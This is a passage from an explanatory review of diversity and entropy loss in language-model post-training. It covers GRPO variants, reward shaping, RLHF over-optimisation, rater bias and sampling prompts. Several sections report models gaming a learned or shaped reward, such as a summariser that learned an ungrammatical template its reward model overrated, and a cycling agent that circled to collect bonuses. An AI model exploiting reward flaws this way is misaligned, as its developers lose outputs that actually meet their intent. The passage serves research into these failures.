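verl's *Recipe* (2025), the project page for these methods in an open-source training library, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. It also gives results on seven mathematics benchmarks. The published averages don't match the individual scores, so the following figures are simple means of those scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO reached 39.1%, clip-higher 39.8%, KL-Cov 41.1% and Clip-Cov 41.7%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 45.2%, 46.5%, 51.6% and 50.6%.

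Neither method guarantees a stable run. One of Yu and colleagues' Clip-Cov runs fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark within 400 updates and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95% to 1%. GRPO's advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is wrong, so the run had almost no training signal left. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training runs, describes a milder case in which a Clip-Cov run did well early on but its answers later became much shorter.

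### Reweighting good and bad answers

Rewarding likely tokens is a major cause of entropy collapse, so another remedy is to give tokens with positive advantages less weight. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell to 0.015 nats when they trained without negative advantages, but was 0.88 when they trained without positive ones. Accuracy was similar, at 42.3% and 42.7%, but pass@64 was higher without positive advantages, at 73.5% compared with 67.7%. Outside mathematics, however, training without positive advantages lowered pass@64 on coding and instruction-following tasks from 55.3% to 44.3%.

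Positive-advantage reweighting multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In the best-performing version, the weight rises by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 otherwise. Final entropy was 0.19, and accuracy was 45.7%, 0.7 points above GRPO.

As a control, Jin and colleagues removed a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens from each update. This reached 44.9%, nearly matching the 45.0% for Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov had a higher pass@64, 75.8% against 73.1%, so choosing tokens by covariance may help with repeated sampling.

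Another approach gives larger advantages to tokens chosen when entropy was high. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2026), motivate it with the finding that high-entropy regions coincide with exploratory steps, such as tokens that connect parts of an argument. But a larger advantage magnifies an update's effect on entropy, whether the update raises or lowers it. Hao and colleagues found that this method accelerated the collapse once entropy had started to fall. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, it ended with slightly lower entropy than GRPO but had the second-highest accuracy of the methods they tried, at 45.5%.

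### Controlling the change in entropy

Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change the entropy and lowers the weight of tokens with large effects, to a minimum of 0.7. It dampens both increases and decreases, so it slows changes in entropy without favouring variety.

Xu and colleagues instead balance the two directions in a method called OPEFO. In each batch, the program adds up the estimated entropy increases, I, and the estimated decreases, D, and computes

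λ = (D − I) / (D + I)

It multiplies the entropy-increasing updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-decreasing ones by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and I is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. How well the totals balance depends on how accurate the estimates are. Xu and colleagues adapt Hao and colleagues' formula by adding a factor of 1 − p. This doesn't change a token's group, but it makes a token with a probability of 0.9 count for a tenth as much.

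OPEFO's entropy stayed steady, and its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 52.4%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. Balancing the entropy flow accounts for only 2.3 points of that 6.9-point gain. The GRPO baseline made eight updates per batch, while OPEFO makes one. When GRPO also made one update per batch and used a higher learning rate, it reached 50.1%, even though its entropy still collapsed almost to zero.

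Three of the studies trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several of these methods. Average accuracy on their mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | Jin and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 45.0 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Entropy term | 45.4 (adaptive) | 44.5 | 47.8 |
| Clip-higher | 44.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0 | 45.7 | 50.7 |
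| KL-Cov | 43.5 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| The study's own method | 45.7 | 48.6 | 52.4 |

The benchmarks and training settings differ, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Clip-higher scored 4.3 points above GRPO in one study and a point below it in another. Each study's own method scored highest in its column, which is a reason to wait for independent comparisons.

### What entropy predicts

High entropy doesn't reliably indicate a better model. In Jin and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks, and was −0.89 on coding and 0.63 on following instructions. Correlations with pass@64 were positive on all five mathematics benchmarks but never above 0.59. Xu and colleagues' entropy bonus produced plenty of entropy, yet its pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 54.9%, against 65.6% for GRPO. (The size of this gap is uncertain,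 because the same row of results has pass@8 above pass@16, which is impossible.)

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six methods. Average token entropy didn't consistently rise or fall with accuracy, either during training or across methods. The models trained with GTPO, a GRPO variant, had almost no entropy left after a quarter of the training but still reached 61% and 71% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. For the smaller model, Clip-Cov produced the highest average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little. The lack of a consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy agrees with Jin and colleagues' results.

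A fall in entropy can mean that a model is making fewer mistakes, because wrong answers tend to have higher entropy. Yu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions from 12 trained models. The incorrect answers had higher token entropy for all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear for 10 of them.

Correct answers also vary in two ways, by strategy and by wording. If p is the probability of a correct answer, and every correct answer uses a valid strategy, the entropy of whole answers splits exactly into these parts:

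H(answer) = H(correct or wrong) + (1 − p) H(wrong answers) + p [H(strategy) + H(wording given strategy)]

Suppose that every answer has 200 tokens and that wrong answers have an entropy of 80 nats. Two different training runs might change the same model as follows:

| | Before training | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Equally likely correct strategies | 4 | 4 | 1 |
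| Wording entropy, in nats | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Average token entropy, in nats | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Run B has lost three of its four strategies, but its token entropy is higher than run A's because its wording varies more. Both runs earn the same reward, so an entropy bonus would also give run B the higher total score. This is consistent with another result from Jin and colleagues, who found that entropy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with n-gram variety, which measures wording.

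Yu and colleagues measured strategies separately by grouping valid correct answers by their core method. Every training method reduced the effective number of strategies, to between 84% and 99.9% of its original value. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64 on MATH500, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. These correlations are based on only six and five trained models, respectively, and Yu and colleagues call them exploratory.

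## Reward shaping, reward models and human preference data

Entropy bonuses and clipping change how a policy learns from a reward. The reward itself can also narrow a policy if a developer adds bonuses to it that favour the wrong behaviour, or if it comes from a model of human judgements that contains errors and biases.

### Shaping bonuses

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an untrained policy may never reach it. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards for signs of progress, such as getting closer to a goal. These rewards can greatly speed up learning, but they can also make a useless behaviour optimal.

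Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it received rewards on part of each circle and no penalty on the rest.

The same thing happens in a small task. An agent starts at S and can step to M, which is nearer the goal. From M it can either step back to S or finish at the goal for a reward of 10. The developer adds a bonus of 1 for every step from S to M, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Going back and forth forever gives 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

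Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rule this out. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, this total is −Φ(s₀). It is the same for every policy, so the bonuses can't change which policies are optimal.

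In the small task, suppose M has a potential of 1 and the other states have 0. The step from S to M now gives a reward of 0.99, and the step back gives −1. The discounted return from a full lap is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. Going straight to the goal returns 0.99 + 0.99 × (10 − 1) = 9.9, the same as without any bonuses.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus that can't be written in this form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. If the original bonus in the example had been 0.1 instead of 1, the direct route would still have been best, at 10.0 against about 5.0 for circling.

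Potential-based bonuses do not change which policies are optimal, but they can determine which of several good behaviours a policy learns first. Suppose an agent starts two steps from each of two goals, one to its left and one to its right, and each goal gives a reward of 10. The halfway point on the left has a potential of 1, and every other state has a potential of 0. Both routes have the same return. But an algorithm that updates after every step, and has not yet learned to estimate later rewards, gets +0.99 for stepping left and nothing for stepping right. The policy will tend to go left more often and find the left-hand goal first. The drift and sampling luck described earlier can then make the preference permanent.

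Shaping can also affect algorithms that wait for the complete return. The bonuses from state s onwards add up to −Φ(s), so shaping has the same effect as subtracting a baseline of Φ(s) from the return. Chung and colleagues' experiments showed that a baseline can change which action a policy settles on.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

In RLHF, the reward is a model's prediction of what people would prefer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines over-optimisation as training that continues to raise the predicted reward but no longer improves the outputs by the standard the prediction is meant to approximate.

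The best-known case comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons of summaries. This worked well with a suitable KL penalty. Labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only with supervised learning.

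They then trained a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, human preference fell further below the reward model's predictions, until labelers tended to prefer summaries with lower predicted rewards.

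One of the most heavily optimised policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. The task limited summaries to 48 tokens, so the divergence averaged at least 5 nats per token. A typical token was therefore well over a hundred times as likely under this policy as under the supervised model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes the policy's published samples, which all follow one ungrammatical template. They contain misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise", and one ends with "pls halp".

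The plea for help may have come from a quirk in the reward models. Stiennon and colleagues tested two later ones on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised the smaller model's score about two-thirds of the time and the larger model's only about a quarter of the time. Neither is the reward model that produced the strange template, so the connection is a guess.

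This kind of collapse has a different cause from collapse among equally good answers. Suppose that a reference model nearly always writes good summaries, which the reward model scores at 1, and writes a worthless template once in a million times, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 1.5. By the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, the best policy uses the template this often:

| β | Share of summaries that use the template |
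|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.03 | 95% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% |

A fairly small change in β takes the policy from almost never using the template to almost always using it. If the template and the good summaries had earned equal scores, the template would have stayed a million times less likely than the good summaries at every β.

Over-optimisation and mode collapse also need different tests. People who read one summary at a time can see that an over-optimised policy has become worse, but they need to compare several to detect mode collapse among good answers. Restoring variety does not fix over-optimisation, because a policy's outputs can be varied and still all be bad. The summariser did not undergo policy collapse as defined here, since the reward it was trained on went up.

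Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for their KL penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus that discourages collapse to a single mode, and it keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the penalty with preventing extreme over-optimisation.

Paying people to judge every policy is expensive, so later studies often use a setup from Gao and colleagues (2023), in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and a smaller model is trained to imitate it. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the smaller model's size and training data reduces over-optimisation but does not remove it. DPO has no separate reward model, but DPO-type methods can over-optimise too. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*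 (2025) studies this problem, also using Reddit summaries, and proposes reweighting the training examples to keep the policy closer to its starting point.

### Typicality bias

A reward model can also narrow a policy without preferring anything as strange as "pls halp". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters favour text that is familiar and easy to read, and that this typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse. They measure how typical an answer y is by its log-probability under the reference model, and write the reward as

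r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp(α log π_ref(y)/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

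For answers of equal quality, the policy therefore raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If α equals β, the power is 2, so odds of ten to one between two equally good answers become a hundred to one.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating. It often did, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one large base model as the reference and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its relative typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

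They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs. They did not match these answers on correctness, because most of the datasets had no separate ratings for it. GPT-4, rather than people, had labelled one of the datasets.

The estimates of α aren't in the same units as the values of β that developers use, so comparing them directly makes the bias look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues' regression uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. If the reward model reproduces the bias exactly, odds of 10 to 1 become 11 to 1 at β = 0.1, 37 to 1 at β = 0.01 and about 5 million to 1 at β = 0.001. The bias could therefore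 have little effect or a very large one, depending on the KL penalty.

It is also uncertain how much of raters' preference for typical text is a bias. Clear, fluent text is more probable under a base model and may also be more helpful, and matching answers on correctness doesn't remove that difference. Stiennon and colleagues' data give some support to this explanation. When labelers compared summaries from a small supervised model, they preferred the one with the higher log-probability under supervised models about 60% of the time. When they compared summaries from models trained on human feedback, that rate fell to 50% or less. If raters simply liked typical text, the preference should have persisted.

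Typicality bias can't explain every collapse. Raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order, so among equally good answers, the reference model's most likely answer stays the most likely. But the over-optimised summariser produced text that its reference model would almost never have produced. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's. Zhang and colleagues' measurements also show that variety in one model's poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and then to 10.8% after DPO, so most of the loss came before the model was trained on any preference data.

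### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Even if the model gives nearly the same list every time, the jokes within it can differ from one another. The user's program can then pick one at random, using the stated probabilities as weights.

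In theory, if a prompt asks a fully collapsed model only for a list, the model can do no better than an even spread over a fixed list. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the model can reproduce its base model's uneven distribution. This shows only that the method could work, and the stated probabilities may still be wrong. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet named US states with probabilities, and the average over ten trials was close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

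Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten or so commercial and open models. On creative writing it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety, measured by embeddings, as asking for one answer at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
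| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement comes from asking for a list. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories.

Verbalized sampling also helped when GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote mathematics questions for training smaller models. After training on 1,000 questions, the smaller models averaged 30.6% accuracy if the questions had been written one at a time, 34.3% if they had been written in lists and 36.1% if they had been written with verbalized sampling. A user can ask for less typical answers by setting a probability limit in the prompt, such as below 10% for each answer. Lower limits gave more variety.

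Zhang and colleagues note that generating five answers takes more time and computation than generating one, and that quality drops if a single list is too long. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones, which sometimes wrote worse answers.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a later comparison, was less favourable to verbalized sampling. It tested the method against a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. Within the first 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Some of the gap is due to the placement of the instructions, because the plain request did about as badly with GPT-4o when it was in the system prompt. Even so, asking for probabilities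 did not help much with this kind of task.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, give the clearest evidence that a collapsed model can still have the information it needs to sample correctly. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Six changes to the wording and a prompt with step-by-step instructions for a sampling algorithm helped little. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right probabilities, though this was easy because the prompt had already stated them.

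Their test on opinion surveys is harder because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o either answered 100 survey questions in the role of 100 different people or estimated the distribution of answers in a single call. The error, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match the real survey results, was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the estimate. Verbalized sampling performed about the same as the estimate. An error of 0.22 is still large, and one estimate for a whole population doesn't supply answers for individual people. For uses that need individual answers, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the question from call to call, which reduced the error of the simulated people by 21%.

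### When raters disagree

Most reward models combine the judgements of all raters into one score. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A perfect fit to the ratings gives A an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the best policy under a KL penalty is:

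| β | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | under 10⁻¹⁵ |

The reward model is correct here, and more ratings wouldn't change the result. With a small β, the policy gives almost all its probability to the response that a modest majority of raters prefer. Setting β = 1 reproduces the raters' split only because the reference model gave both responses equal probability. If it had favoured A by nine to one, A's share would have been 93%.

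Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a term equal to −log π(y), which is an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, regardless of the reference model. An entropy bonus that strong would also spread probability over the vast number of nonsensical texts, so the paper proposes a conditional version for language.

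Matching the split in people's preferences isn't always what they want. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that picks answers at random in those proportions gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users the one they prefer, compared with 60% if it always gives A. A policy that could tell which group a user belonged to would do better than both. If the question has a correct answer and 40% of raters are mistaken, a policy that matches the split gives the wrong answer 40% of the time.

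In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward can't represent groups with conflicting preferences. Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. If one group prefers answer A, the other prefers answer B, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, the best policy under this objective gives each answer half the time, even if the groups are 99% and 1% of the raters. A very small group, or one that exists only because of noise in the ratings, can therefore have a large influence.

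The method protects minorities but does not necessarily preserve variety. Suppose there is also a compromise answer, C, which both groups value at 0.8. The worst-off group does best if the policy always gives C. A pooled reward would favour A instead. Skobelev and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it wins comparisons. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. A comes first even though its average value is only 0.6, compared with 0.8 for C, because comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

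## Where language models lose diversity after pretraining

Human preference data enters at only some stages of post-training. Researchers can measure how much diversity each stage removes by comparing checkpoints of the same model.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF. They trained versions of the same base models with each method, for summarisation and for following instructions. They also tested best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. They measured how well each version handled inputs unlike its training data and how varied its answers were in wording and meaning. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than the SFT models, but their answers were much less varied, both for a single prompt and across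 prompts.

This comparison shows how much diversity RLHF removes relative to SFT, but not how much SFT had already removed. Another early study, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at each step of the pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs.

### Three training routes for Olmo 3

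Karouzos and colleagues followed the loss through Olmo 3, whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. One checkpoint was the base model. The others came from three training routes:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and RLVR.
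- **Instruct** went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples contained no reasoning and came from more sources, including three versions of GPT.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its six checkpoints came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks:

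| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers per prompt, was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the score was 1.3, so 16 answers contained little more variety than one.

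The Instruct row omits a step: Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Its diversity therefore fell from 100 to 38, rose to 62, and then fell to 39 and 34. SFT can evidently increase a model's diversity as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues plausibly attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, but the two datasets also differ in content and format, and retraining a collapsed model may itself have an effect. The recovered diversity could also have come from the new examples rather than from the base model.

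DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because Think had little diversity left, though they did not test this separately. Once a model has narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs are both close to what it would already write, so the difference between them changes it less. The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting point, with diversity rising slightly in Think and falling in Instruct. On GSM8K, Instruct's loss in this one stage was equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

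RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but its training changed the model less. It solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judging model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons. RL-Zero's stories probably stayed as varied as the base model's because its reward had nothing to do with stories. The kind of reward also mattered, as a version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the diversity and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

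The Olmo results come from one model family at one size. Researchers disagree about which stage reduces diversity most. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In Zhang and colleagues' poems, discussed earlier, most of the loss came at SFT. The Olmo results suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the training data, since two models that went through the same stages lost diversity at different ones.

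### Suppressed reasoning and removed errors

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself make their answers less varied. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models answered at once. Accuracy fell by 8% on the instruction-following test and by 32% on geometry problems, but the answers hardly became more varied. Stories were a small exception, as their embedding diversity rose by 0.046.

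On GSM8K and algebra, the contradiction score rose without the reasoning, but the embedding score stayed the same. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to a wider range of wrong answers. They conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights and that switching off the reasoning can't reverse it. The test covered only final answers, so it can't show whether the reasoning had become less varied.

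Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Genuine narrowing made up the smallest share of the loss on the coding benchmark HumanEval, at under 10%. Its share was 38% on MBPP, another coding benchmark, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. The coding figures may be too low, because embeddings made for ordinary text can miss differences in how programs work. On a measure of program structure, Think's correct HumanEval solutions had a diversity of 0.53. Correct solutions from the base and RL-Zero models had a diversity of 0.89, but those solutions were for MBPP.

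Narrowing can also reduce the benefit of majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. On the algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero version for mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15% and Think's by 7%. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse, but this can't affect the vote because correct answers to an algebra problem all end in the same result. RL-Zero may have gained more because its wrong answers were also more varied.

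### How fine-tuning data narrows a model

A model that fits its SFT examples closely also reproduces how varied they are. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this with short stories labelled by topic. They made training sets of about 200,000 stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each. The fewer topics the training set had, the less varied the model's stories were.

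In Springer and colleagues' experiments, models wrote less varied stories when they trained on more examples of the same kind or fitted the examples more closely. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones, possibly because a larger model can fit a narrow dataset more closely.

Olmo 3 Think's training data was probably narrow because the answers in it came from two related teacher models. Millions of answers from two such models may be less varied than a smaller number from many authors, even if the prompts are diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who value variety to collect answers from several models with different training.

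However, how often something appears in the data doesn't always predict how often a model will repeat it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five simple prompts such as "Tell me a story". Each model received each prompt 1,000 times. Of the 20,000 resulting stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and more than half mentioned a lighthouse.

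One of the four models was a version of Olmo 3, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. They compared how often the words occurred per million words of text:

| | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

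Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of the 11 words. These stories made up 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual material, which would leave lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

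Hamilton and Mimno found documents from which the model could have learned the pattern, but they did not retrain the model without them. In the DPO data, they also counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, DPO should not make lighthouses more likely. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the work when they describe it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

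Fixed chat templates are another possible cause. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that structured templates reduce the variety of meanings and topics in a model's outputs. This is plausible because the markers appear in nearly all fine-tuning examples but rarely in pretraining text, so a model can learn to associate them with a narrow kind of answer. It also fits janus's observation that text-davinci-002 chose random numbers much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter. Karouzos and colleagues removed only the reasoning from Think's answers, so their test doesn't rule out an effect of the template.

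### Preferences that base models already have

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that SFT mostly reveals preferences that a model learned in pretraining. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another open model family. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and RLVR raised it only slightly.

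They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors to separate the preferences SFT reveals from those it teaches. The metaphors taught the model the form "[topic] is a …" but did not cover the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or use any of the comparisons under study. The model still developed a favourite comparison for four of the topics. For example, it often called time a river, although none of the training metaphors mentioned a river.

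Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and checked whether the model repeated its central comparison. If the comparison was already the model's most common, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model generated afterwards. If it had been the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%. The model adopted none of the implausible comparisons with food, such as "time is a sandwich", and still compared time to a river in 48% of cases.

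They conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up limits this claim, because the model learned the implausible comparison for time once it appeared five to seven times in a dataset of about a thousand examples. Commercial datasets may repeat a pattern thousands of times. Springer and colleagues also found that stories became narrower or broader with the range of topics in the training data. A consistent bias in the data can therefore affect what the model writes, even if a single odd example may not.

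Fortier and colleagues also found that some prompts make a base model converge on its preferred outputs without any fine-tuning. This is compatible with the high diversity that other researchers measured in base models. Suppose a base model is asked for a metaphor about time, and it answers like a chatbot in 20% of its responses and like a novelist in the rest. It uses a river in 80% of its chatbot answers and 10% of its novelist answers, so rivers appear in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of its metaphors. If fine-tuning makes the model always answer like a chatbot and changes nothing else, the share rises to 80%, even if the fine-tuning data never mentions a river.

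In this example, the chatbot's preference for rivers existed before fine-tuning, which removed the mixture of styles that had diluted it. The right prompt may still produce the novelist's metaphors, but ordinary requests no longer do. Pretraining data may also include text by earlier chatbots, in which case some of a base model's preferences could come from those chatbots' post-training.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

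Jang and colleagues, whose GPT-4o experiments showed that a model can describe a distribution it fails to sample from, also traced where the failure comes from. They gave models five target distributions, such as a fair coin or an even choice from 1 to 5, and compared 200 answers with each target. The table shows the average error, again as a share of probability:

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
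|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also sampled poorly, but instruction tuning increased the average error in all three families. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so RLHF isn't necessary for this increase. In OLMo-2, an earlier Olmo model, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Unlike in Olmo 3 Think, every stage increased the error, and DPO added about as much as SFT.

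Further training does not have this effect by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned version but continues pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions. Its error was 0.17, slightly lower than the base model's. Jang and colleagues also varied the size of the instruction-tuning update directly:

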